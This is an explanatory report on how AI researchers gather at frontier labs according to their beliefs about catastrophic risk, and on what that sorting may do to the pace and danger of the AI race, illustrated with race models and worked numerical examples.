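# How researchers' sorting into AI labs by risk belief affects the AI race

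## Why it matters where worried researchers work

Sorting by risk belief happens when AI researchers with similar views on the dangers of advanced AI end up at the same company. Researchers may choose a company for its attitude to risk, managers may hire them for their views, or colleagues who disagree may leave. These companies compete to build the most powerful AI systems, and some of their senior researchers think such systems could kill everyone. Whether the worried researchers gather at one company or work across all of them may therefore matter to the public as well as to their own careers.

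### Frontier labs and the race between them

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies or divisions of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Their main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists three uses for it: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research (making models less likely to cause harm). All three need the same chips, so using more for one leaves less for the others.

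Labs race when each tries to build the most powerful systems before its rivals and takes less care than it would without competition. Gan attributes this to two incentives. A lab that builds them earlier can expect to make more money, and it bears only part of the danger its speed adds. That danger is a shared hazard, the risk of a disaster that would harm every lab and the public, whichever lab caused it. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. The inputs are judgments made for a worked example, so the size of the gap is only suggestive.

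Ordinary investment theory recommends waiting when a mistake would be very costly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why that advice can fail in an AI race. If the same disaster would strike a lab whether it or a rival moved first, the disaster doesn't affect the lab's choice between moving first and moving second, so the choice depends on the prize. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), described this pressure: a lab may want to be responsible, but others can cut corners to catch up, "and this pushes all to speed up". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is mostly about the United States and China, warns that a race would also divert time and money from safety research and encourage secrecy.

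So far, outside rules do little to limit how fast labs develop AI. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, but as Gan points out, it leaves each lab free to go as fast as it likes. Much of any restraint therefore has to come from the people who work in the labs.

### Catastrophe estimates

A catastrophe estimate, or p(doom) in industry slang, is the probability that a person or lab gives to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable, irreversible disaster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put his at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

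Such figures are hard to compare. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Hubinger's figure is above 10% for the next decade alone, but gave no deadline for Amodei's range. Two people can also agree on the number and disagree about what to do, since one may think that a careful lab should stay in the race and the other that nobody should be racing.

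The risk estimate that matters in a race is the one a lab's decision-makers act on. A lab is cautious if its decision-makers act on a higher estimate than their rivals do, and aggressive if they act on a lower one. Both terms are relative, and neither is a judgment of any company. What decision-makers say about risk is a poor guide to the estimate they act on. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) complains that the heads of the big labs speak often about the risk and have done too little about it.

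### Researchers' bargaining power

Frontier labs find it much harder than most companies to replace an employee who objects to their plans, because very few people can do the work. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, reports that an accomplished technologist once estimated that perhaps 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. A 2025 Reuters story carried by Gulf Times gives estimates from a few dozen to around a thousand. The pool has grown since the technologist's guess, but supply follows demand slowly because a doctorate in the right speciality takes years. According to Euronews (2026), this talent is increasingly concentrated in a small number of frontier labs.

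Pay reflects the shortage. At the time of the Reuters story, top OpenAI researchers regularly earned over $10 million a year, compared with roughly $540,000 in salary and equity for a top engineer at a big technology company. Labs also pay to keep researchers from joining rivals. Fortune (2025) reported retention bonuses of more than $2 million at OpenAI, and contracts at Google DeepMind that reportedly pay some researchers their normal salary to sit idle for six to twelve months before they may join a competitor.

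A researcher who leaves takes away more than a pair of hands. Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, notes that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge, and that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the colleagues who remain. This gives employees staff restraint: the power to slow or change a lab's decisions by objecting, refusing work or leaving. (The economist Albert Hirschman's terms for objecting and leaving are voice and exit.)

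This power has limits. Managers control budgets, and a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, and that when people resign over a company's direction, others take their places, "often with similar ideas". Employees' formal rights are weak even at Anthropic, which has an unusual structure. Their special class of shares carries voting rights only on certain limited matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Some researchers told Axios that they expect to lose their leverage as AI does more of AI research.

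Bargaining power does not by itself push a lab towards caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse and got him back. Three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas) lost their seats (Fortune, 2024). How scarce employees use their power depends on their beliefs, so it matters how those beliefs are distributed across labs.

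### How labs become sorted

Some researchers choose a lab for its attitude to safety. Two executives left OpenAI in 2020, worried that it was putting commercial products ahead of safety, and went on to co-found Anthropic. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had by then become the main beneficiary of such choices. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined in late 2025, wrote that he felt more comfortable there than he would at some competitors because of its attitude to safety. Mark Xu, in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, suggests that a strong safety culture also attracts researchers by making a lab a more pleasant place to do safety research. Xu had also heard secondhand that many people joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind.

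Labs also choose researchers, but hiring discussions are private, so there is less evidence about how they do it. The Brookings essay mentions an urge at some unnamed labs to hire only "true believers" who will be less critical. One source told Axios that Amodei has expressed the opposite concern, about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. A manager who screens for commitment to the mission may simply want people who care, but will still end up with a narrower range of views.

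Some researchers leave because their views on risk differ from their lab's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that people focused on AGI safety there were "being increasingly marginalized". The effect of leaving depends on where the researcher goes. Someone who moves to a more cautious lab widens the gap in risk beliefs between labs, while someone who quits the industry, as Bengio urges every safety-minded employee to do, leaves the frontier labs as a group with fewer worried staff. Others start their own labs. In Gan's model, an additional lab makes every lab race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. Someone who leaves over safety to start a more careful lab may therefore still speed up the race.

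Many researchers change labs for reasons that have little to do with risk. Axios describes the same small group moving among the frontier AI labs for pay, computing power and the freedom to pursue a favoured technical approach. In mid-2026 the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and Axios does not link either move to views about catastrophe. Even where researchers do sort by risk belief, the sorting is far from complete. Carlsmith thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person at Anthropic, the lab known for worrying about AI risk.

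Staff can also come to agree without any sorting, because people absorb the opinions around them. Carlsmith names this as a danger of working at any AI company, along with the influence of owning its shares. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. An outsider who finds similar opinions throughout a lab cannot tell from that alone whether staff already held them when they joined or adopted them there.

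### Two hundred researchers, two labs

In a hypothetical example, researchers move between two labs, Ash and Birch, without changing their minds about risk. Each lab has 100 researchers. Of the 200, 80 put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 80 at 10%, and 40 at 40%. At first each lab employs half of each group, so both are mixed labs, whose staff span the field's range of estimates. Then 40 people from each lab swap places, and both become sorted labs, where colleagues hold similar estimates.

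| | Staff at 1% | Staff at 10% | Staff at 40% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, mixed | 40 | 40 | 20 | 12.4% |
| Birch, mixed | 40 | 40 | 20 | 12.4% |
| Ash, sorted | 80 | 20 | 0 | 2.8% |
| Birch, sorted | 0 | 60 | 40 | 22.0% |

Nobody has changed their mind, and the average across all 200 researchers is still 12.4%. But suppose Ash asks five randomly chosen researchers to review each new model before release. Before the swap, all five come from the 1% group in fewer than one review in a hundred. After the swap, this happens in nearly one review in three, and the chance of having at least one reviewer from the 40% group falls from about two in three to zero.

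The example suggests that the most aggressive labs lose their internal dissent, as Ash has lost everyone in its most worried group. It also suggests that labs' risk estimates move further apart. Some of this happens immediately because the swap changes who works at each lab, which widens the gap between the two averages from zero to 19 points. It is unclear whether the gap then keeps growing, with Ash's staff talking mostly to one another and drifting below 2.8% while Birch's drift above 22%.

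The remaining claim is that employees lose the power to restrain an employer when they leave. Twenty researchers who would resign over a reckless release can put pressure on Ash's managers only while they work there. Birch's managers now face more of this pressure, but Birch probably needed it less. The two effects don't simply cancel out because the hazard is shared, and Birch's care does not protect anyone from an accident at Ash.

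### The case for putting the worried in one place

When the 20 most worried researchers are split between Ash and Birch, they are a minority at each lab and managers can overrule them. If they all worked at Birch, they might run it. Several people who replied to Xu argued along these lines, saying that strong safety researchers may learn more from one another in one place and that a smaller company may be easier to influence than Google. One person wrote that Anthropic could perhaps become "the one actually good scaling lab" (meaning frontier lab), and that having at least one seemed good for the world, but found it hard to say why. Carlsmith felt worse about an industry without Anthropic than about the present one.

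Xu worried that Google DeepMind, which has its own computers and a great deal of talent, might build the smartest models anyway. In that case, its safety department would matter more than the comfort of the people in it. Carlsmith accepts a version of this objection. He lists group-think, reluctance to criticise Anthropic and over-exposure to a single point of failure among the drawbacks of concentrating worried researchers there, but he still joined the company.

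How much one careful lab can improve safety depends on its rivals. In Gan's model, if one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all labs together, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. A cautious lab might do more by getting ahead and setting the standard, but then it has to race. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* points out that the belief that strengthening one's own lab is good for the world "can't be true for all labs at once".

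Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, thought the labs differed far more in belief than in conduct. Calcalist quoted him as saying that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Nolan reported that he found staff at Anthropic who understood the risks well and were "locked in a race to get there first". This is one man's account, given in protest, though two senior Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of it. If he is right, gathering worried people in one lab does not by itself make that lab move more slowly.

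### Where the evidence comes from

The claims draw on several kinds of research. Race models, in which developers trade safety against speed, can show what follows from a difference between labs, but Gan's model treats each lab as a single decision-maker, so nobody inside it can object or resign. Experiments can show how people behave under competition. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed in pairs, without colleagues, and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Surveys record what researchers believe, and employment records and news reports show who moved where. Accounts of disputes inside labs come largely from the people who lost them.

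No single study appears to cover how researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk affect where they work, how those choices affect what their employers do, and how the employers' actions affect the outcome of the race. There is no data on the last step because the race is still going on.

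## Race models in which labs disagree about the risk

No AI race has finished, so economists and philosophers study races with models. They describe each lab with a few numbers, such as how capable it is and how much it wants to win, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab would gain by changing its own. Each lab in a model acts on a single estimate of the risk, however its staff arrived at it, and most models give every lab the same estimate. Sorting by risk belief would make those estimates differ, so the models relevant to sorting are those in which labs disagree.

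### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. Skimping on precautions therefore raises both a team's chance of winning and the chance of disaster if it wins.

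A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss the team feels when somebody else wins. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the expected payoffs as s for the winner and (1 − e)s for each loser, where s is the winner's safety level. The paper uses the model to study pledges to give away part of the winner's profits, which make a race safer by reducing e.

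Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. The trailing team can still win by taking fewer precautions, but it has to make up the whole gap, so its safety level must fall to just below s − D. It could then expect about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It will hold back as long as

s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ D/e.

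The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, because that gives it the best chance of surviving to enjoy the prize. This level is D/e, or full safety if D/e is greater than 1. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. The trailing team would have to lower its safety level to 0.3 to win, and its expected payoff is 0.3 either way.

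Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over teams with random capabilities. When enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and capabilities range over the same scale as precautions, their formulas give a risk for two teams of 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone knows every team's capability. For five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Halving enmity lowers the two-team, full-information risk from 67% to 42%. Knowing capabilities increases the risk because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

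### Adding disagreement about the danger

In the original model, all the teams share a correct view of the risk. The extension below is this report's own and changes only that assumption. Team i believes that a winner with safety level s causes a disaster with probability k(1 − s), where k can differ between teams. The true value of k is 1, so a team with k = 0.8 underestimates the probability of disaster by a fifth. Both teams know each other's k but still disagree.

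By its own reckoning, the trailing lab can expect about 1 − k(1 − s + D) if it overtakes, and (1 − e)(1 − k(1 − s)) if it holds back. Holding back is at least as good when e(1 − k + ks) ≤ kD, which gives

s ≤ D/e − (1 − k)/k.

The last term is what the trailing lab's optimism costs in safety. The less a rival fears a disaster, the readier it is to gamble on winning, and the more precautions the leader has to give up to stay in front. There is a floor, because the trailing lab cannot go below zero precautions. A leader whose safety level equals its lead, D, is therefore out of reach. Putting these together, the leader chooses

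s = min(1, max(D, D/e − (1 − k)/k)).

The k in this formula is the trailing lab's. The leader's k does not appear because the leader prefers more safety to less as long as it still wins, whatever it thinks of the danger.

Of the two hypothetical labs, Birch now holds the cautious belief (k = 1) and Ash the aggressive one (k = 0.8). If the labs were mixed, both would hold the average belief, 0.9. The lead is again 0.3 and the enmity 0.5.

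| Labs | Leader | Trailing lab | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | Ash (0.8) | Birch (1) | 0.60 | 40% |
| Sorted | Birch (1) | Ash (0.8) | 0.35 | 65% |
| Mixed | either (0.9) | the other (0.9) | 0.49 | 51.1% |

If each sorted lab is equally likely to lead, the average risk is 52.5%, only 1.4 points more than with mixed labs. The risk differs by 25 points depending on which lab trails. These figures assume that the more worried lab is right, and nobody knows whether it is. If k were 0.8 instead, every risk in the table would be a fifth lower and the ranking would be the same.

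Wider disagreement can reverse the effect of sorting. Once the trailing lab's k falls below about 0.77, the leader is at the floor of 0.3, and the risk stays at 70% even if the trailing lab worries less. In the earlier example, sorting changed the average catastrophe estimate from 12.4% at both labs to 2.8% at Ash and 22% at Birch. If k is proportional to these estimates and Birch is right, k is about 0.13 at Ash and about 0.56 at a mixed lab. Both are below 0.77, so the risk with mixed labs is 70% whichever one leads. With sorted labs, the risk is 70% when Ash trails and 40% when Birch trails, an average of 55%. Sorting makes the race safer in this case because one lab is worried enough not to chase the leader.

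The finding that the safest arrangement has the aggressive lab in front depends on a simplifying assumption by Armstrong and colleagues, that the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. Under that assumption, an aggressive leader takes every precaution its lead allows. A real lab that thought the danger trivial might prefer to release its product earlier or use the computing power to serve customers. If Ash led but chose a safety level of 0.3, half of what its lead allowed, the risk would be 70% and it would be safer for Birch to lead.

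Sorting may also change which lab leads, since a lab whose caution attracts many skilled researchers may pull ahead. If that raised Birch's chance of leading from one half to three quarters, the average risk in the table would rise from 52.5% to about 59%, because Ash would trail more often. The behaviour of the trailing participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also suggests that falling behind leads developers to take more risks.

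### The most optimistic lab acts alone

A lab that thinks the danger is small can also do harm without a race, by being the only one willing to do something risky. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits are greater than the costs and sprays, so the planet cools anyway. They call this pattern the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, someone acts too often, because the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

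Suppose four labs could each release a powerful system, and releasing it would be bad for the world, with a true value of −1. Each lab's estimate is that value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each lab releases the system if its estimate is above zero. Each lab has about a 16% chance of releasing it, so the chance that all four hold back is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. At least one lab therefore releases the system about half the time, even though the labs' estimates are unbiased and all of them want what is best for everyone. With five labs, this happens 58% of the time.

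The size of the curse depends on how widely the labs' errors vary, which sorting can affect. If mixing the staff halved the standard deviation of those errors, the chance that at least one of the four labs would release would fall from 50% to 9%. If sorting doubled the standard deviation, the chance would rise to 77%. Mixing helps only with errors that differ between colleagues, so if the whole field is wrong in the same direction, every lab will be too.

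Sorting does more damage here than in the two-lab race because one optimist among the four is enough to cause harm. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when a plan needs everyone's consent. If every lab must sign an agreement to slow down, the lab that sees the least danger can block it. They compare this to a veto in the United Nations Security Council.

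Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent can correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking what its estimate would mean if it were the most optimistic one. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, an agent acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. When two agents could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and when four could, only if it is above 1. Few companies would apply such a rule to a product their rivals might release first. The model also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on who acts, an assumption AI labs often reject when they justify racing.

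### Racing because the rival is less careful

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players deciding when to deploy AGI. In the simple version, the disaster they would share doesn't affect the choice to go first. It does when a player thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, because the player then expects going first to make a disaster less likely. Tan calls this motive "benevolent preemption". The extra incentive, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the perceived difference in the two systems' chances of being safe.

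For example, suppose AGI costs 10 to build, a disaster costs 100, and a player gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe. If it gives the rival's system the same chance, it deploys once AGI is worth 20. If it gives the rival's system a 45% chance, it deploys once AGI is worth 10, and at 40% it deploys however little AGI is worth. This added incentive to deploy grows with the cost of the disaster, so a player who fears disaster most and trusts its rival least has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan interprets the public statements of Amodei, Altman and xAI founder Elon Musk this way, since each has presented his own lab as a safeguard against less trustworthy ones.

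This differs from the earlier result that a cautious lab in second place makes the race safer, because in the extended Armstrong model Birch worries about AI but judges Ash's precautions correctly. Suppose instead that Birch thinks Ash's AI is only 80% as likely to work safely as it really is. Birch then has more reason to overtake, and Ash's safety level can be at most D/(1 − 0.8(1 − e)), which is 0.5, so the risk rises from 40% to 50%. For the risk to reach 65%, as it does when Ash is in second place, Birch would have to think Ash's AI was only 29% as likely to work safely as it really is. Moderate distrust therefore removes only part of the benefit of having the cautious lab behind.

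Sorting gives Birch a reason to distrust Ash, since Birch's staff know that people who share their beliefs about the risk have left Ash. The people best placed to tell Birch that Ash was being more careful than it looked would also have left.

### Racing and pacing over time

In all the models so far, the labs choose only once. Real labs can watch each other and respond, which makes pacing possible, meaning that labs deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can adjust their speed at any moment, from a full stop to a flat-out race, while safety research advances steadily. There is no danger while the best AI is within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the chance of disaster grows with the gap between the two, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

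In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing holds because a firm gains little by pulling ahead. The other firm races to catch up, and the leader then has to choose how far past the safe point to go before it pauses. Pacing is an equilibrium over a wider range of danger when safety research progresses faster or firms are more patient.

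Both labs in this model know how high the danger is. If they disagreed, each would pace only if pacing made sense by its own estimate, so the less worried lab would probably decide whether they both paced. Suppose Birch thinks the danger is in the high range and Ash thinks it is in the low one. Ash will race whatever Birch does. If the researchers were mixed, the two labs would share an estimate in the middle and might both pace. Sorting cannot help here, because the lower of two estimates is never higher than their average. Mutual restraint is therefore the clearest case against sorting in these models, although sorting sometimes helps in the one-shot race.

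The two approaches also differ on whether it helps for labs to know more about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder when firms can hide their capabilities until they release a product. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals raises the risk, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what they learn later. Labs that release new models every few months look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

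A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with that exchange and ask why such firms might fail to stop. In their model, each firm decides when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, the race ends at a definite point. They then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a middle level of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. At a high level, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

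Both firms again know the true danger, but a rival that sees no danger would behave much like the crazy type. Sorting could therefore cause a race through reputation alone. Birch may notice that nobody worried about the danger still works at Ash, conclude that Ash will never stop, and keep going itself, even without knowing what Ash's managers think. Faster monitoring can at first make things worse at the middle level of trust, because each firm would rather wait until it has seen the other stop.

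Whether a formal agreement holds depends on beliefs in a similar way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example of a pact between states in which winning the race is worth up to 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and both players put the chance of doom at 10% or more. Neither gains by breaking the pact unless it thinks it has at least a 74% chance of winning. That threshold is 1/(1.5 × 0.9), where 0.9 is the chance of avoiding doom. If we apply the three estimates of doom held by staff at Ash and Birch, a player at 1% would break the pact at a 67% chance of winning, a player at 10% would break it at 74%, and a player at 40% would never break it. The threshold changes little between 1% and 10%, so among players who are not very worried, confidence in winning matters more than the exact estimate of doom.

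### The number of labs and the limits of restraint

Researchers who leave over safety sometimes found their own labs, so sorting can also change the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays them. When a fixed pool of resources is spread across more firms in their model, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Their result is more pessimistic than that of Armstrong and colleagues in that, above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they would expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

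Dziuda explains why in an account of the research published by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a catastrophe happened, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The authors' summaries don't mention firms disagreeing about the danger, but this argument suggests that firms that disagreed might still act alike. A worried firm that sees AGI as a bad bet and an unworried one that sees it as a good bet would both race. This fits Coxon's impression that the labs differ more in what they believe than in what they do.

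Gan's model allows a rough estimate of the effect of beliefs. In it, a lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by some minimum amount. Under a common rule, the minimum is 0.0025. For a racing lab it is 0.083, about 33 times as much, mostly because each month of delay lowers the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. Labs therefore go much faster when they race, and the risk is 75%, compared with 6% under the common rule.

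All three labs in Gan's model estimate the hazard correctly. If they all thought it was half its true size, each month of waiting would seem half as useful, and they would accept a month's wait only for a true reduction of at least about 0.165. Gan works out a case with nearly the same requirement, in which arriving early counts twice as much towards the prize. In that case, the labs put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, and the risk rises from 75% to 81%. If the labs instead thought the hazard was twice its true size, they would require a true reduction of only about 0.04. That is close to the requirement in Gan's case where arriving early counts half as much, in which research takes 8% of computing power and the risk falls to 49%.

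Halving the estimate of the danger therefore adds about 6 percentage points of risk, while doubling it removes about 26. Racing labs are already close to their top speed, so they can slow down much more than they can speed up. In a sorted industry, the aggressive lab would do only slightly more harm and the cautious lab a good deal less, but a cautious lab controls only its own part of the hazard. If one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule and the others carried on as before, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 61%.

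Labs can also partly offset the safety concessions their own staff win. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by racing harder, so the risk falls only to 54%. If a lab's cautious staff won a larger safety budget but no limit on speed, their managers might respond in a similar way.

Models differ on how one lab's restraint affects its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a firm makes a credible commitment to caution. In Gan's model with three labs, a small cut in one lab's speed leads the others to slow down if the winner's prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab would keep anyway, and to speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a small cut leaves the others' speed unchanged and only a larger one slows them.

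## Models of how sorted groups form their estimates

The race models take each lab's estimate of the danger as given. Economists and psychologists have separately studied how people in the same organisation come to hold similar beliefs, mostly with schools, hospitals, banks and armies in mind. Applied to AI labs, their models fairly consistently predict that colleagues will come to agree. They are less clear on whether different labs' beliefs will also move further apart.

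### Joining, hiring and leaving

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model, in which people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who resemble their existing staff, and people who don't fit in leave. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, explain that this cycle makes an organisation's members more and more alike. It should also make organisations less like one another. Temple University's *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* describes a study of how much different personality traits contribute to both effects.

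The total effect can be large even if each step is fairly weak. Suppose one researcher in five is very worried about AI. These researchers are half as likely as others to apply to Ash (the more aggressive of the two hypothetical labs), half as likely to get an offer if they apply, and twice as likely to leave each year. In the long run, only about 3% of Ash's staff will be very worried, instead of 20%.

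Tests of the model have had mixed results. In *Do People Make the Place?*, people chose between job offers from the same two organisations. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reanalysed data on managers, professionals and technical employees, and found no relationship between personality similarity and who left.

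Both tests concerned personality, which applicants and employers can only guess at. Views on AI risk are easier to sort by because many researchers state theirs in public. But disagreements over risk are also easy to confuse with other conflicts. Jackson and Chung warn that conflict between occupations can look like conflict between personalities. Similarly, a dispute over computing power between a lab's safety and product teams could look like a disagreement about catastrophic risk.

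Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, pointed out that this is difficult to study by experiment. People choose their surroundings and then help to shape them, so the two are hard to separate, and assigning people to groups at random removes the choice.

### Why managers and staff both gain from agreeing

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, by Besley and Ghatak, gives an economic reason for like-minded managers and workers to seek each other out. In its model, a manager hires a worker for a project whose chance of success depends on the worker's effort. Some workers care about the organisation's mission and so value success for its own sake, though less if they would have preferred a different mission. The manager can also pay a bonus for success. When workers have no better offer elsewhere and value success less than the manager does,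 the best bonus is half the difference.

For example, suppose the manager values success at 0.6.

| | Worker shares the mission | Worker prefers another mission |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's own value for success | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bonus for success | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Chance of success | 45% | 35% |
| Manager's expected gain, before the fixed wage | 0.20 | 0.12 |

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a worker who shares the manager's mission works harder for a smaller bonus. If two managers had each hired a worker who shared the other's mission, a manager and a like-minded worker could both do better by pairing up. Pairings are therefore stable only when everyone works with people who share their mission.

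They count this as an argument for letting each school choose its own mission, because every school becomes more productive. The same gain is less welcome in an AI race, because if sorting makes an aggressive lab's staff work harder, that lab goes faster.

Sorting can also change what the labs do. Besley and Ghatak represent the mission as a number between 0 and 1 and show, in a simple example, that a manager who can commit to a mission in the contract will choose the midpoint between the manager's ideal and the worker's. Let 0 stand for no precautions and 1 for full precautions. If Ash's manager wants 0 but its worker wants 1, Ash settles on 0.5. Birch, the cautious lab, also settles on 0.5 if its manager wants 1 and its worker wants 0. If the workers swap places, Ash moves to 0 and Birch to 1, the furthest apart they can be, although nobody's preferences have changed. A manager who cannot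 commit to a mission in the contract picks the one they prefer, whoever works there.

Once staff and managers agree, changing course becomes harder. A new policy might raise the value the manager places on success from 0.60 to 0.65 but lower the worker's from 0.30 to 0.20. The manager would reject it, since the loss of effort would outweigh the gain from the policy. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why public bureaucracies resist reform. The same resistance would protect safety rules that staff believe in at Birch, but make new ones harder to introduce at Ash.

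Pay and resources limit how much researchers sort by risk belief. *Competition and Screening with Skilled and Motivated Workers* models two firms competing for one worker. Workers sort by motivation only if the firms' technologies are not too different; otherwise, only the more efficient firm hires. A lab with far more computing power than its rivals might therefore attract both worried and unworried researchers.

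AI researchers disagree about facts as well as goals, while the workers in Besley and Ghatak's model differ only in their goals. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) models sorting by belief. People prefer colleagues who would make important decisions the way they would, so managers screen applicants for similar beliefs and applicants choose managers the same way. Van den Steen finds that agreement is greatest among a firm's key employees. It is also greater at older and more successful firms, if their staff make important decisions and their manager holds firm views. If labs are similar, the senior researchers with the most power to object will be the most likely to agree with their managers.

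Van den Steen also warns that when firms with strong shared beliefs do well, the success may have come first and strengthened the beliefs. If a lab grows quickly while its staff become more confident that the risk is manageable, that doesn't show they are right.

### What departures do to an average

Suppose Ash has five researchers, whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 2%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and Birch has three, whose estimates are 20%, 30% and 40%. Ash's two most worried researchers then move to Birch, one after the other.

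| | Ash's estimates (%) | Ash's average | Birch's estimates (%) | Birch's average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 2, 5, 10, 30 | 9.8% | 20, 30, 40 | 30% | 20.2 |
| After the 30% researcher moves | 2, 2, 5, 10 | 4.75% | 20, 30, 30, 40 | 30% | 25.25 |
| After the 10% researcher moves | 2, 2, 5 | 3% | 10, 20, 30, 30, 40 | 26% | 23 |

Ash's average falls by more than two thirds, though no researcher has changed their estimate. The gap between the labs widens when the first researcher moves and narrows when the second does. The second researcher's 10% estimate is above Ash's average but below Birch's, so the move lowers both averages, and Birch's by more. The gap would have widened again only if that estimate had been above 15%. If both researchers had left the industry instead, Birch's average would have stayed at 30% and the gap would have reached 27 points.

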